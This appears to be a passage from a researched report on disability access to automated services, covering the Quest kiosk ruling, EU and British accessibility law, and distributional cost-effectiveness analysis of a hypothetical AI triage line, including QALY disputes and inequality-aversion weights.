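A modification can be reasonable even if other customers lose something. In a case Gee cited, a man in a wheelchair and his wife arrived at a sold-out cinema and found a father and son in seats meant for wheelchair users' companions. The father and son refused to move, and the manager said company policy prevented him from making them. The courts ordered the cinema to give companions priority for those seats if they arrived at least ten minutes before the film.

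The customer does not always have to ask for a specific change first. Quest argued that nobody had requested the modifications before the suit, but Gee replied that Quest knew, or should have known, that blind people could not use the kiosks.

The plaintiffs wanted a screen reader, magnification, tactile controls, private speech through headphones and Braille instructions. The iPads already had a screen reader. The plaintiffs' expert, Rachael Montgomery, suggested software that would start it when a patient plugged in headphones, or a $309.75 keypad with its own headphone jack. One keypad for each of 2,000 centres would have cost about $620,000 before installation and programming. Quest did not claim that it couldn't afford the changes, but it objected to the work of rewriting software, training staff and running two systems during a rollout that would take years. It also needed the kiosk's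 only port for a camera that scanned insurance cards.

Gee agreed that the changes would be an undue administrative burden and would fundamentally alter the kiosk programme. One of her reasons was that federal kiosk regulations were on the way, so Quest might have to rebuild its machines twice. That reason is a weak basis for deciding later cases because the government had only asked for comments on possible rules, an early stage of a process that can take years or end without a rule.

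Her reasoning about the camera is more worrying. Quest had added a feature that blind patients could not use, which then became a reason not to make the kiosk usable for them. Here the case came closest to weighing other patients' convenience against blind patients' access. That conflict did not excuse the violation, but it helped Quest avoid a more ambitious remedy. It would not have arisen if Quest had bought kiosks with a headphone jack.

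Courts also differ over how good a substitute has to be. Volokh (2026), in *No Shoes, No Service, Even if You Claim a Disability*, quotes a July 2026 ruling about a man who said an impairment prevented him from wearing shoes. The judge held that a 7-Eleven store could enforce its footwear rule because the rule was a legitimate health and safety measure, and that remote purchasing options accommodated the man adequately. A company might cite this ruling to defend a separate channel for disabled customers, but leaving speech output off a kiosk does not protect anyone's safety, and Quest lost because its substitute, help from a phlebotomist, was not reliably available.

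### European and British rules

European law relies more on rules that apply before anyone sues.

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Accessibility Act | Companies that make or supply certain products and services, including ticket machines | Accessible hardware and software | Applies from 28 June 2025, with long transition periods for older machines |
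| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Compliance with EU accessibility requirements | Originally 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Anyone who provides a service to the public | Reasonable adjustments, planned in advance | In force since October 2010 |

The European Accessibility Act would settle the question that the American courts left open, but only for some machines. Boryana Gotsova, a Bulgarian compliance adviser, summarises its kiosk rules for the Law Office of Lainey Feingold. New ticket machines, cash machines and travel check-in machines must offer speech output, let customers use their own headsets and have adequate contrast. The act also requires machines to let customers extend time limits, which would help people with tremors. But it covers only terminals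 for listed services such as transport and banking. Medical care is not listed, so a blood laboratory's kiosk would probably fall outside it.

The exceptions are generous. A company that proves a disproportionate burden can offer limited accessibility on all its machines or full accessibility on only some. Countries can also let machines already in use stay for up to 20 years after they entered service. A railway that installed an inaccessible ticket machine in 2024 might keep it until 2044, although any replacement would have to comply.

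The AI Act's "high-risk" category covers uses such as selecting job applicants and deciding who receives public benefits, but not an ordinary check-in kiosk or a voice system that sells tickets. The Act's accessibility duty does not apply directly to driverless cars, which fall under separate vehicle-approval laws.

Britain's Equality Act covers far more services but judges the details by what is reasonable. A business must anticipate the needs of groups such as blind people or wheelchair users before anyone complains, and it cannot charge disabled customers for the adjustment. In Quest's case, the Act would have differed little in practice from American law, since Gee held that the need was obvious without a request.

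British courts consider other people when they decide what is reasonable. In *FirstGroup v Paulley* (2017), a wheelchair user could not board a bus because a woman with a sleeping child in a pushchair would not leave the wheelchair space. The UK Supreme Court held that the driver should have done more than ask once, perhaps by insisting or by stopping the bus for a few minutes. It did not require the company to remove a passenger who still refused to move.

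## Estimating gains and losses with distributional cost-effectiveness analysis

Disability law can require an operator to remove a barrier, but it doesn't measure how much each group gains or loses from a service. A public health service needs to estimate this because its budget is limited. If it pays for a text channel for people whom a voice system can't understand, it has less to spend on nurses and operations, and some other patients will be less healthy.

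Health economists use cost-effectiveness analysis to compare such gains and losses. The ordinary version adds them up across the whole population. Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) also estimates who gains and who loses.

### Ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis

Suppose a health service for 100,000 people has an online form that asks about symptoms and advises whether to see a doctor. Blind people find the form hard to use. The health service considers replacing it with an AI telephone line, which would help blind people. But the line would often fail to understand people with severe speech impairments, who can type their answers into the form. At extra cost, the health service could add a text channel with human staff.

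Economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, so ten years in health rated at 0.7 count as seven QALYs. The table shows hypothetical changes in people's lifetime QALYs under each option.

| | Voice only | Voice and staffed text |
|---|---|---|
| 93,000 other people | 0 | 0 |
| 6,000 blind people | +0.20 each | +0.20 each |
| 1,000 people with severe speech impairment | −0.60 each | 0 |
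| Cost | £6 million | £20 million |

Each blind person gains the equivalent of about ten weeks of full health, and each person with a speech impairment loses the equivalent of about seven months. With voice only, blind people gain 1,200 QALYs and people with speech impairments lose 600, so the population gains 600 QALYs for £6 million, or £10,000 per QALY. Adding text raises the net gain to 1,200 QALYs and the total cost to £20 million, or about £16,700 per QALY. But the text channel itself costs £14 million and restores 600 QALYs, so its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio is about £23,300 per QALY.

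Whether £23,300 is too much depends on the health opportunity cost, which is the health lost elsewhere because money was spent on this option. If other care produces one QALY for every £20,000, then other patients lose 300 QALYs when £6 million is spent on the voice line, and 1,000 when £20 million is spent on both channels.

net health benefit = QALYs gained − (cost ÷ cost of one QALY elsewhere)

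Voice only: 600 − (£6,000,000 ÷ £20,000) = +300

Voice and text: 1,200 − (£20,000,000 ÷ £20,000) = +200

Both options are better than keeping the form, and voice only is the better of the two by 100 QALYs. That is an average of about nine hours of full health for each of the 100,000 people. An ordinary analysis would therefore recommend voice only, which takes seven months from each member of the smallest group.

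### How DCEA divides the total

Economists at the University of York developed DCEA. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Asaria, Griffin and Cookson, 2015) explains the method using England's bowel cancer screening programme, which posts test kits to people aged 60 to 74. The paper compares the standard programme with no screening and with two versions that each add a different kind of reminder letter.

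The analyst first estimates each group's lifetime health without the new service. This baseline has to cover the whole population, because people who never use the service may still lose care when money moves to it. In the triage example, suppose people with severe speech impairments can expect 55 QALYs over their lives, blind people 60 and everyone else 70.

The analyst then estimates how the service changes each group's health. This depends on how many people need it, can reach it and choose to use it, and on how much it helps those who do. For bowel screening, Asaria and colleagues assumed that the disease was equally common in every group, so most of the difference between groups came from how many people used the service. In the least deprived areas, excluding those with the most residents from the Indian subcontinent, 73% of women returned the screening kit. In the most deprived areas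 with the most such residents, only 38% of men did.

The loss of 0.60 QALYs in the triage example could come from a similar chain. Suppose that a person with a severe speech impairment needs urgent advice 40 times in their life, that the voice line fails on half of those occasions, and that 3% of the failures delay treatment enough to cost one QALY:

40 × 0.5 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.60

Next, the analyst converts the cost into lost health and decides who bears that loss. The standard screening programme cost £72 million over the lifetime of a million people. At £20,000 per QALY, that is a loss of 3,600 QALYs. Asaria and colleagues spread the loss evenly across the population, which they called "convenient but not evidence based", so a group with 10% of the population lost 360 QALYs.

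Applied to the voice line, even spreading takes 0.003 QALYs from each of the 100,000 people, or about a day of full health.

| Voice only | Direct change, QALYs | Opportunity cost | Net change | Net change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people (93,000) | 0 | −279 | −279 | −0.003 |
| Blind people (6,000) | +1,200 | −18 | +1,182 | +0.197 |
| Severe speech impairment (1,000) | −600 | −3 | −603 | −0.603 |
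| Everyone (100,000) | +600 | −300 | +300 | +0.003 |

With the text channel, the opportunity cost is 0.010 QALYs each, or a little under four days.

| Voice and staffed text | Direct change, QALYs | Opportunity cost | Net change | Net change per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people (93,000) | 0 | −930 | −930 | −0.010 |
| Blind people (6,000) | +1,200 | −60 | +1,140 | +0.190 |
| Severe speech impairment (1,000) | 0 | −10 | −10 | −0.010 |
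| Everyone (100,000) | +1,200 | −1,000 | +200 | +0.002 |

The text channel removes the direct loss to people with speech impairments, but they still bear the same small opportunity cost as everybody else, so they are no better off than they were with the form. In effect, most of the money for the channel comes from the 93,000 people who gain nothing from either option, each of whom gives up about two and a half more days of full health.

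### Summarising the distribution

Adding each group's net change to its baseline gives its lifetime health under each option.

| Lifetime QALYs per person | Online form | Voice only | Voice and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 70.000 | 69.997 | 69.990 |
| Blind people | 60.000 | 60.197 | 60.190 |
| Severe speech impairment | 55.000 | 54.397 | 54.990 |
| Average | 69.250 | 69.253 | 69.252 |
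| Gap between the healthiest and least healthy groups | 15.000 | 15.600 | 15.000 |

The voice-only option raises the average slightly more but widens the gap by 0.6 QALYs. No option has both the higher average and the smaller gap, so the choice depends on how much total health people are willing to give up for a more equal distribution, which economists call inequality aversion.

In the screening example, the standard programme improved every group's health compared with no screening, but it also raised every measure of inequality because better-off people returned more kits. Choosing between the two reminders involved a trade-off like the one in the triage example. A letter to everyone produced 1,000 more QALYs per million people than a more expensive letter sent only to disadvantaged areas, but the targeted letter left health more equal.

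### What would change the ranking

The choice between the triage options is sensitive to the assumed cost of producing a QALY elsewhere.

| Cost of one QALY elsewhere | Net QALYs, voice only | Net QALYs, voice and text |
|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | +138 | −338 |
| £20,000 | +300 | +200 |
| £25,000 | +360 | +400 |
| £30,000 | +400 | +533 |

The text channel is the better option once that cost exceeds about £23,300. All four values have some support in England. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments to fund, has long used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to judge value for money. But *Population Health and Health Inequality Impacts of the National Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Screening Programme* (Premji, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used an estimate of £13,000 per extra QALY, based on actual NHS spending.

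The government has since raised the range that NICE uses for technology appraisals to £25,000 to £35,000, with the stated aims including support for the life sciences sector. In the triage example, an analyst who moved from £20,000 to £25,000 for this reason would reverse the ranking, even though £14 million would still buy the same amount of care elsewhere. What a government is willing to pay for new medicines is a poor measure of what other patients lose. The higher range also may not apply to a triage line. Before the change took effect, NICE (2026) was still waiting for a decision on whether the higher range would cover the HealthTech programme.

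Who bears the opportunity cost matters less here. Disabled people may use more health care than others and so lose more when a health service cuts it. If people with severe speech impairments bore twice an even share of the text channel's opportunity cost, they would each lose 0.02 QALYs, still far less than the 0.60 the channel saves them. They are 1% of the population, and they would be better off without the channel only if they bore more than about 86% of the opportunity cost.

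The chance that a failed call harms somebody matters much more. If 3.5% of failed calls led to the loss of a QALY instead of 3%, the two options would tie at +200. If only 1% did, the text channel would restore 200 QALYs at £70,000 each, which would look like very poor value. An analyst is unlikely to know this percentage to within half a point, especially before the line opens. Asaria and colleagues handled such uncertainty by running their model more than 1,000 times, each time drawing the inputs from a range of plausible values. For the triage line, the share of runs in which each option does better would be more informative than a single total.

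### How NICE uses DCEA

NICE began setting out formal rules for DCEA in May 2025. A company that wants the NHS to buy its product can submit a DCEA as supplementary evidence, and NICE's committee may accept a higher cost per QALY if the product substantially reduces health inequality.

Under the method NICE prefers in its *Support document* (2025), analysts divide England into fifths by neighbourhood deprivation and report the health gained, the opportunity cost and the net change for each fifth. They assume that every group is equally likely to use the treatment unless there is evidence otherwise. The main analysis spreads the opportunity cost evenly, and two further scenarios put up to 24% of it on the most deprived fifth and as little as 16% on the least deprived. NICE doesn't want analysts to give a QALY extra weight because of who receives it, so the committee weighs who gains and who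 loses in discussion.

These rules have rarely been used so far. NICE's *Monitoring and implementation of the health inequalities modular update* (2026), a paper for its board, found only two medicines for which a company had submitted such evidence and a committee had published its views. For pembrolizumab, a cervical cancer treatment, the committee criticised the analysis but accepted that the medicine might reduce inequality and said this could affect the acceptable cost. For zanidatamab, a biliary tract cancer treatment, the committee considered the effect on inequality negligible, partly because few people would be eligible. NICE says it expected low numbers because it designed the rules for exceptional cases and companies need time to collect the data.

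### Results from health programmes

Premji and colleagues' study shows how a DCEA can reveal that a programme helps some groups and harms others, which an ordinary analysis misses. England invites men to a single scan in the year they turn 65 to look for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst without warning. The researchers simulated five million men using programme and hospital records. They estimated that the screening programme produces a net gain of 317 QALYs but that people in the most deprived fifth of areas lose 106.

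The programme takes money from other care, and people in the most deprived areas lose more from that than they gain from screening. Premji and colleagues attribute this to differences in the need for screening. Only 17% of the eligible men lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, against 22% in the least deprived. Men in the most deprived areas were also less likely to attend (67% against 83%). The result depends partly on an uncertain estimate of who loses when the NHS cuts other spending. The University of York's *Distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA)* page lists a 2026 report on how policymakers should interpret "contrasting evidence" about who benefits from NHS money.

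#### Comparing effects across diseases

A loss of 106 QALYs is hard to judge without knowing what is typical. Cookson, Kaur and colleagues (2026) propose a common scale in *A Method for Comparing Health Inequality Impact Magnitudes*. They illustrate it with an imaginary treatment for sickle cell disease that gives one QALY to each of 500 people and costs £40,000 per person. At £30,000 per QALY, the opportunity cost is 667 QALYs.

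| Fifth of the population | QALYs gained | Opportunity cost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most deprived | 180 | 133 | +47 |
| Second | 167 | 133 | +34 |
| Third | 87 | 133 | −46 |
| Fourth | 41 | 133 | −92 |
| Least deprived | 25 | 133 | −108 |

The treatment reduces the population's total health but narrows the gap between rich and poor areas. Subtracting the bottom row from the top one gives a reduction of 155 QALYs in that gap. This ignores the middle groups, so Cookson and colleagues fit a straight line through all five net changes and measure the difference between its ends, which is 174 QALYs. They then divide this by the opportunity cost to compare programmes of different sizes, which gives 26% here.

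Repeating the calculation for hypothetical treatments of 1,336 diseases in England gave effects ranging from a 33% increase in inequality to a 45% reduction. The researchers tentatively suggest calling an effect small if it is below 5% of the opportunity cost, medium from 5% to 10%, and large above 10%. About one in six of the treatments would reduce inequality by 10% or more.

These results depend mainly on where patients live, because Cookson and colleagues assumed that every group would be equally likely to use each treatment and benefit equally from it. They acknowledge that this may understate how often treatments increase inequality. Published DCEAs may also overstate how often programmes improve equity. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Comes of Age* (Cookson, Griffin and colleagues, 2021) describes a review of 54 studies that examined effects on equity. The programme had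 a favourable effect in 78% of them and an unfavourable one in only 6%. Researchers may be more likely to study programmes meant to help disadvantaged people, or to publish favourable results.

### Applications to AI

No distributional cost-effectiveness analysis of an AI system appears to have been published. The closest argument for one concerns breast screening, where AI can help read mammograms. Roadevin and Hill (2025), in *AI Interventions in Cancer Screening*, point out that this helps only women who attend screening. Attendance in England fell from 74.9% in 2018 to 66.4% in 2023, and it is lower among women from deprived areas and ethnic minorities. Women who don't attend have the worst outcomes because doctors often find their cancers late.

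Roadevin and Hill argue that AI could also make these women worse off. If it costs more than it saves, the money has to come from other care, which poorer people tend to need more. If it finds more cancers, more women will move from a scan every three years to one every year, which leaves less of the screening budget for persuading others to attend. They estimate that for each year of full health (one QALY) gained by women who attend, other NHS users might lose about two. This would happen if the NHS paid nearly £30,000 per QALY for AI when it could gain a QALY elsewhere for about £15,000.

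They want AI screening to be at least cost-neutral and preferably cost-saving, with the savings spent on reaching women who don't attend. This rule would protect non-attenders from cuts elsewhere, but it would reject both versions of the triage line, even though each improves health overall, and any AI tool that prevented many deaths at a small extra cost. Savings would help non-attenders only if someone spent them on outreach, and the health service could fund outreach from its general budget whether or not it bought AI.

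Roadevin and Hill's point about the comparator is stronger. Most evaluations compare AI with screening as it is now, but the same money might do more good if spent on reminders or home visits. In a review they cite, all ten methods examined increased attendance. They recommend DCEA for assessing breast screening but don't carry one out.

Ordinary economic studies of AI are more common, and mostly favourable. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* (2026) found that 21 of 40 studies reported cost savings and another 17 reported that the technology was cost-effective. The savings came mainly from AI doing or assisting with work that people had done, such as interpreting images. In a service like the triage line, those people may also help when the AI fails. *A Systematic Review of the Methods and Quality of Economic Evaluations* (2026) covered 17 studies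 of AI in cancer screening and diagnosis. Their main results were also favourable, but became inconsistent when researchers varied the assumptions.

Few of these studies examine who benefits. El Arab and Al Moosa's 2025 review of 19 economic studies of clinical AI found that equity was often underreported. *Economic Evaluations and Equity in the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of AI for medical imaging, describes gaps in research on equity and costs.

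Machine-learning researchers have developed a simpler measure that covers part of the same ground. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, judge software that predicts illness by its net benefit to each subgroup. The usual formula is

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

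where n is the number of people and t is the lowest risk at which doctors would treat somebody. Suppose that doctors treat anyone with at least a 10% risk, which means they accept nine unnecessary treatments to catch one real case. If the software correctly flags 80 people in a group of 1,000 and wrongly flags 200, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.058. That is as good as catching 58 cases with no false alarms. The measure tells a hospital more than accuracy does about whether the software helps each group, but it leaves out what the software costs and who loses care to pay for it.

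### Groups defined by deprivation

Most DCEAs would miss the problem with the triage line because they group people by deprivation, income or ethnicity. If the disabled people in the example were spread evenly across the fifths of the population, each fifth would gain 60 QALYs from voice only, and the analysis would show no effect on inequality.

The result could be even more misleading if disabled people were concentrated in poorer areas. Suppose that 30% of each disabled group lived in the most deprived fifth of areas, with 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% in the progressively less deprived fifths. The net change from voice only would then fall steadily from +120 QALYs in the most deprived fifth to zero in the least deprived. The gap between those two fifths would narrow by 120 QALYs, or 40% of the opportunity cost, a large reduction on Cookson and colleagues' scale. A health service could truthfully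 report that the line reduces health inequality between areas, even though the line harms the least healthy group in the population.

NICE allows other groupings if there is a good reason for them, but analysts also need data on those groups. National statistics give life expectancy by area much more readily than by severity of speech impairment. Analysts can choose the groups by asking the people affected. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations* (Stanimirovic, 2025) describes a planned Canadian DCEA of remote eye screening. A panel of 35 to 50 patients, experts and decision-makers would select the social characteristics to analyse.

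Assuming equal use by default is just as risky for automated services. If an analyst assumed that people with speech impairments used the voice line as successfully as everyone else, the calculation would omit the loss of 600 QALYs. Testing the line beforehand with people from each group would show how successfully each group uses it, but not how much health people lose when a call fails, which takes longer to find out.

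DCEA is also hard to apply outside health care. The method counts costs that fall on a health budget, but a robotaxi company spends investors' money and passengers' fares. An assessor could estimate each group's change in completed trips or waiting time, but has no equivalent of the £20,000 figure for converting the company's costs into trips lost elsewhere.

### The dispute over QALYs and disability

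Many disability advocates object to QALYs because they can make saving a disabled person's life count for less. Suppose the triage line sends two people to hospital in time, one in full health and one who is blind, and each lives ten more years. If the analyst rates a year of life with blindness at 0.8, saving the blind person counts as eight QALYs, while saving the other counts as ten. The US National Council on Disability argued in 2019 that QALYs devalue disabled people's lives. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

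The estimates depend heavily on who rates each state of health. Researchers usually ask the general public to imagine a state and rate it, but people who live with a disability often rate their own lives higher than the public does. Using disabled people's ratings would make extending their lives count for more. It could also make improvements in their health count for less, since someone whose health is already rated 0.95 out of 1 has little room to gain.

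Defenders of QALYs reply that a health service has to compare treatments somehow, and that counting only years of life would ignore the benefits of pain relief and hip replacements. One compromise gives every added year the same value, whoever lives it, and counts improvements in quality of life separately. This avoids valuing disabled people's added years less, but it also gives a treatment no extra credit for making the added years better.

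In a DCEA, a low quality-of-life rating can also work in disabled people's favour, because it lowers their baseline and makes them count as worse off. The ratings therefore affect measured inequality. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* compares the most and least deprived fifths of the population. The gap in life expectancy is 11.25 years when researchers adjust each year for quality of life, but 16 years when they count only years without disability. The second method implicitly rates a year with a disability at zero, the same as death, and few disabled people would accept that rating in exchange for higher priority.

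Changing the ratings would miss some of what people lose when a service excludes them. The questionnaire most often used to calculate QALYs covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, but not privacy or having to rely on a stranger. For example, a QALY analysis of Quest's check-in kiosks might have found almost no loss, because blind patients apparently still got their blood tests.

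For the triage line, the assessor could at least report, alongside the QALYs, how many people in each group can describe their symptoms without help. If the line became voice-only, that number would fall among people with severe speech impairments, even if none of them ever became ill because of a failed call.

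## Weighing one group's gain against another's loss

The voice-only version of the triage line produces more health in total, but adding a staffed text channel spares people with severe speech impairments a large loss. Cost-effectiveness figures alone cannot determine which version to choose. Economists have a formula for weighing total health against its distribution, and philosophers have proposed several rules that don't use a formula, but these approaches don't all lead to the same choice.

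### Counting gains to the worse off for more

The usual formula comes from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on income inequality. It converts an unequal distribution into its equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the level which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution:

EDE = [Σ f × h^(1 − e)]^(1/(1 − e))

Here f is a group's share of the population, h is its lifetime health in QALYs, and Σ means adding up the groups. The inequality aversion parameter, e, states how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. If e is zero, the EDE is the ordinary average. As e grows, the EDE falls towards the health of the worst-off group. (At exactly 1 the formula breaks down, and the geometric mean takes its place.)

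With the online form, average lifetime health is 69.25 QALYs. If e is 2, the EDE is 1 ÷ (0.93/70 + 0.06/60 + 0.01/55), or 69.12. As Asaria and colleagues explain, the difference between the two figures is the health per person that a decision-maker with that e would give up for complete equality. Here it is about seven weeks, but it would be 14 months if e were 10.95.

For small changes it is easier to work with weights. Compared with a gain to someone who can expect 70 QALYs, the same gain to someone who can expect h counts

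(70/h)^e

times as much. If e is 1, a gain to a blind person counts 1.17 times as much as a gain to one of the 93,000 other people, and a gain to a person with a severe speech impairment counts 1.27 times as much. Losses get the same weights. The net changes per person are −0.003, +0.197 and −0.603 QALYs with voice only, and −0.010, +0.190 and −0.010 with the text channel. Multiplying each by the group's size and weight gives a score for each option, with the online form at zero.

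| e | Weight, blind people | Weight, speech-impaired people | Score, voice only | Score, voice and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +300 | +200 |
| 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.18 | +323 | +322 |
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.27 | +333 | +387 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 3.34 | +262 | +1,501 |
| 10.95 | 5.41 | 14.02 | −2,342 | +5,095 |

The text channel scores better than the voice-only option once e exceeds about 0.67. But the voice-only option still scores better than the form until e reaches about 6.7, because there are six times as many blind people as people with severe speech impairments, and blind people are also in below-average health. The weights slightly overrate the voice-only option, because a person losing 0.6 QALYs becomes worse off as the loss accumulates, so the later part of the loss should get more weight. The full EDE formula accounts for this and puts the second threshold at about 6.1.

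A health service with an e of 3 would therefore judge the voice-only line an improvement if it compared the line only with the form, but a mistake if it also considered the text channel.

#### Relative and absolute differences

Atkinson's weights depend on ratios. If everybody's lifetime health doubled, the weights would stay the same. Serge-Christophe Kolm's measure depends on absolute differences instead:

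EDE = average − (1/a) × ln[Σ f × exp(a × (average − h))]

In Kolm's measure, the parameter a replaces e, and the weight on a gain is exp(a × (70 − h)). If everyone gained ten years, Kolm's weights would not change, because blind people would still be ten years behind. With an e of 5, Atkinson's weight on blind people's gains would fall from 2.16 to 1.95, because the ratio of 80 to 70 is smaller than the ratio of 70 to 60. Neither view is obviously wrong, and the choice hardly matters in the triage example. With an a of 0.15, a typical survey estimate, Kolm's measure also ranks the text channel first and the voice-only option below the form.

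### What the public says when asked

Researchers estimate e by asking people to choose between imaginary health programmes. Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016), in *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, told respondents that the poorest fifth of people could expect 62 years in full health and the richest fifth 74. Programme A would add seven years for the richest and three for the poorest, while programme B would add three for the richest and eight for the poorest. Over seven questions, the researchers lowered programme B's benefit to the poorest from eight years to two and noted when each person switched to A.

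Two later surveys of Americans used much the same questions: *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) and *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* (Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey | Usable answers | Healthy years, worse-off and better-off fifths | Median e | Weight on gains to the worse-off fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
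| Robson and colleagues, England | 244 | 62 and 74 | 10.95 | 7.0 |
| Shimamoto and colleagues, US | 440 | 58 and 72 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Slejko and colleagues, US | 1,290 | 59 and 69 | 12.12 | 6.7 |

The median respondent gave the same answer each time, preferring B when B gave the worse-off group four years and A when B gave them three. The researchers take such a person to be indifferent at 3.5 years, where B gives the worse-off group half a year more than A and the better-off group four years less. The three values of e differ because the questionnaires described different gaps in health, and the same answer implies a larger e when the gap is smaller.

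An analyst who takes e from one population and applies it elsewhere may therefore overstate the weight its people wanted to give the worse-off group. The gap in the triage example is wider than the gap in England, so an e of 10.95 gives people with speech impairments a weight of 14, twice what the English answers implied.

The answers are also noisy. More than half of Shimamoto and colleagues' 965 respondents gave answers that fitted no consistent view. Of the 440 who remained, 286 chose the same programme all seven times. Some may have held extreme views, but repeating one choice was also the quickest way to finish. Slejko and colleagues tested people's understanding first, and only 9% of their valid answers favoured the better-off group, against 33% in the other American survey. The middle half of their estimates still ranged from about 6 to infinity.

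Estimates vary widely with the method. Robson and colleagues cite an earlier face-to-face study in England that estimated e at 28.9, and suggest that people may give more egalitarian answers to an interviewer. In *Specific Egalitarianism?*, Costa-Font and Cowell (2024) asked some people in England to choose a society for an imaginary grandchild without knowing the grandchild's position in it, and asked others to make direct trade-offs. The average estimates for health and income were between about 0.8 and 1.5.

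Median estimates for Norway, at 3.52 in *Inequality Aversion in Health*, and the Netherlands, at 5.36 in the *Equity-Adjusted Net Health Benefit Tool* (2026), fall in between. The Norwegian respondents' e changed when the starting inequality changed, so a single number may not describe anybody's views. In another Dutch study, *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, people generally preferred equal gains for every income group to extra help for the poorest. *How averse are the UK general public to inequalities in health*, a review of 15 British studies, found evidence of aversion in eight, no evidence in two and mixed evidence in five.

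A more basic problem for the triage line is that both programmes in the main questionnaire improved everybody's health, so respondents chose how to share out gains and did not judge whether a gain to one disadvantaged group could justify a loss to another. The groups also differed in wealth or social advantage, not in type of disability.

NICE leaves such weights out because it does not consider the evidence for them robust enough, according to a letter by Sreeram Ramagopalan quoted in Healthcare Economist's *HTA Inequality* (2025).

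### How large e would have to be

An analyst can avoid choosing e by working out which value would change the decision. In *A Threshold Inequality Aversion Parameter Approach to Interpret Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Results*, Pandya, Zhu and colleagues propose finding the e at which two options have the same EDE and comparing it with a plausible range. The more equal option is better if this threshold is below the range, and the option with more total health is better if it is above. If the threshold is inside the range, the decision remains open.

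The value of e at which the preferred option changes varies a great deal. Pandya's slides, *Equity-informative cost-effectiveness analysis*, describe a $2.2 million gene therapy that fails the ordinary cost-effectiveness test but becomes the better option at an e of only about 0.9. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* (Kulkarni, Hutton and colleagues, 2026) compares a weight-loss drug with stomach surgery for older Americans with severe obesity and heart disease. Surgery produced more health on average, but the drug left a smaller gap between Black and white patients. The drug is the better option only if e is at least 14.72.

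Kulkarni and colleagues assumed that e lies between 0.5 and 3.0, so they favoured surgery. Yet at least a quarter of Slejko and colleagues' valid respondents were more averse to inequality than any finite e can express, and they would presumably choose the drug. With this method, people have to agree on the limits of the range instead of the value of e, which is an improvement only when the threshold is far from both limits.

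The triage line's threshold of 0.67 is below all the survey medians above and just below Costa-Font and Cowell's averages, which favours the text channel. But it is just inside the range of 0.5 to 3.0, so an analyst using that range could not decide for or against the text channel. The threshold also depends on how much it costs to produce a QALY through other care. If that cost is £13,000 instead of £20,000, e has to exceed about 2.6 to favour the text channel.

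Pandya and colleagues warn that when there are three or more options, the one with the lowest threshold is not necessarily the best. The health service would have to compare the form, voice only, and the text channel two at a time.

### When both groups start level

Suppose now that people with severe speech impairments can expect 60 QALYs, the same as blind people. Both groups then have the same weight, and the score for voice only against the form becomes

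−279 + (1,182 − 603) × (70/60)^e

This is +300 when e is 0, +972 when e is 5 and +2,852 when e is 10.95. The voice-only option looks better the more the health service cares about inequality, although each person with a speech impairment still loses seven months.

The weights depend on how badly off people are, not on who is harmed. A QALY lost by a person with a speech impairment cancels a QALY gained by a blind person, because both started in equally poor health. Blind people gain about twice as much in total as people with speech impairments lose, so the formula gives a net gain for people in poor health, and a larger e increases that gain. The text channel would still beat voice if e were above about 1.1, but only if it were included among the options.

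In the dispute over robotaxis, neither blind people nor wheelchair users are clearly the worse-off group, so a high e would favour whichever group's total change was larger.

*Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024), by Eduardo Zambrano, examines how much one person may lose for the sake of others under such formulas. Under an Atkinson-type rule, the person could lose their whole income if e is 1 or less, and a fixed fraction of it if e is above 1, however poor they were. Zambrano proposes a minimum income that nobody may be pushed below, with more protection for people close to it. A health service could set a similar limit on losses, but that would be a second rule alongside the formula.

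### Rival rules for the same choice

The table applies several rules to the original example, in which people with severe speech impairments start at 55 QALYs.

| Rule | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest total | Voice only | 300 QALYs, against 200 with text |
| Priority to the worse off | Voice and text | Higher score once e exceeds 0.67 |
| Worst-off group first | Online form | The worst-off group has 55.000 QALYs, against 54.990 with text and 54.397 with voice only |
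| No group made worse off | Online form | Each new option costs at least two groups some health |
| Strongest individual complaint | Voice and text | Nobody loses more than 0.010 QALYs |
| Gains could compensate the losers | Voice only | Gains exceed losses by the most |
| Losers receive compensation | Depends on the price | Payment may cost more than the text channel |

**Greatest total.** The best case for this rule is its impartiality. Someone who did not know which of the 100,000 people they would be could expect slightly more health from voice only than from any other option. But they would be accepting a 1% chance of losing seven months for an average advantage of nine hours over the text channel, and once the line opens, the loss and the gain go to different people.

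**Priority to the worse off.** Prioritarianism holds that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. It attaches no value to equality itself, so it never justifies harming one group merely to close a gap. Its practical weakness is that somebody has to choose the value of e. It can also justify a serious harm to one disadvantaged group if another gains enough, as in the voice-only case when both groups start at 60.

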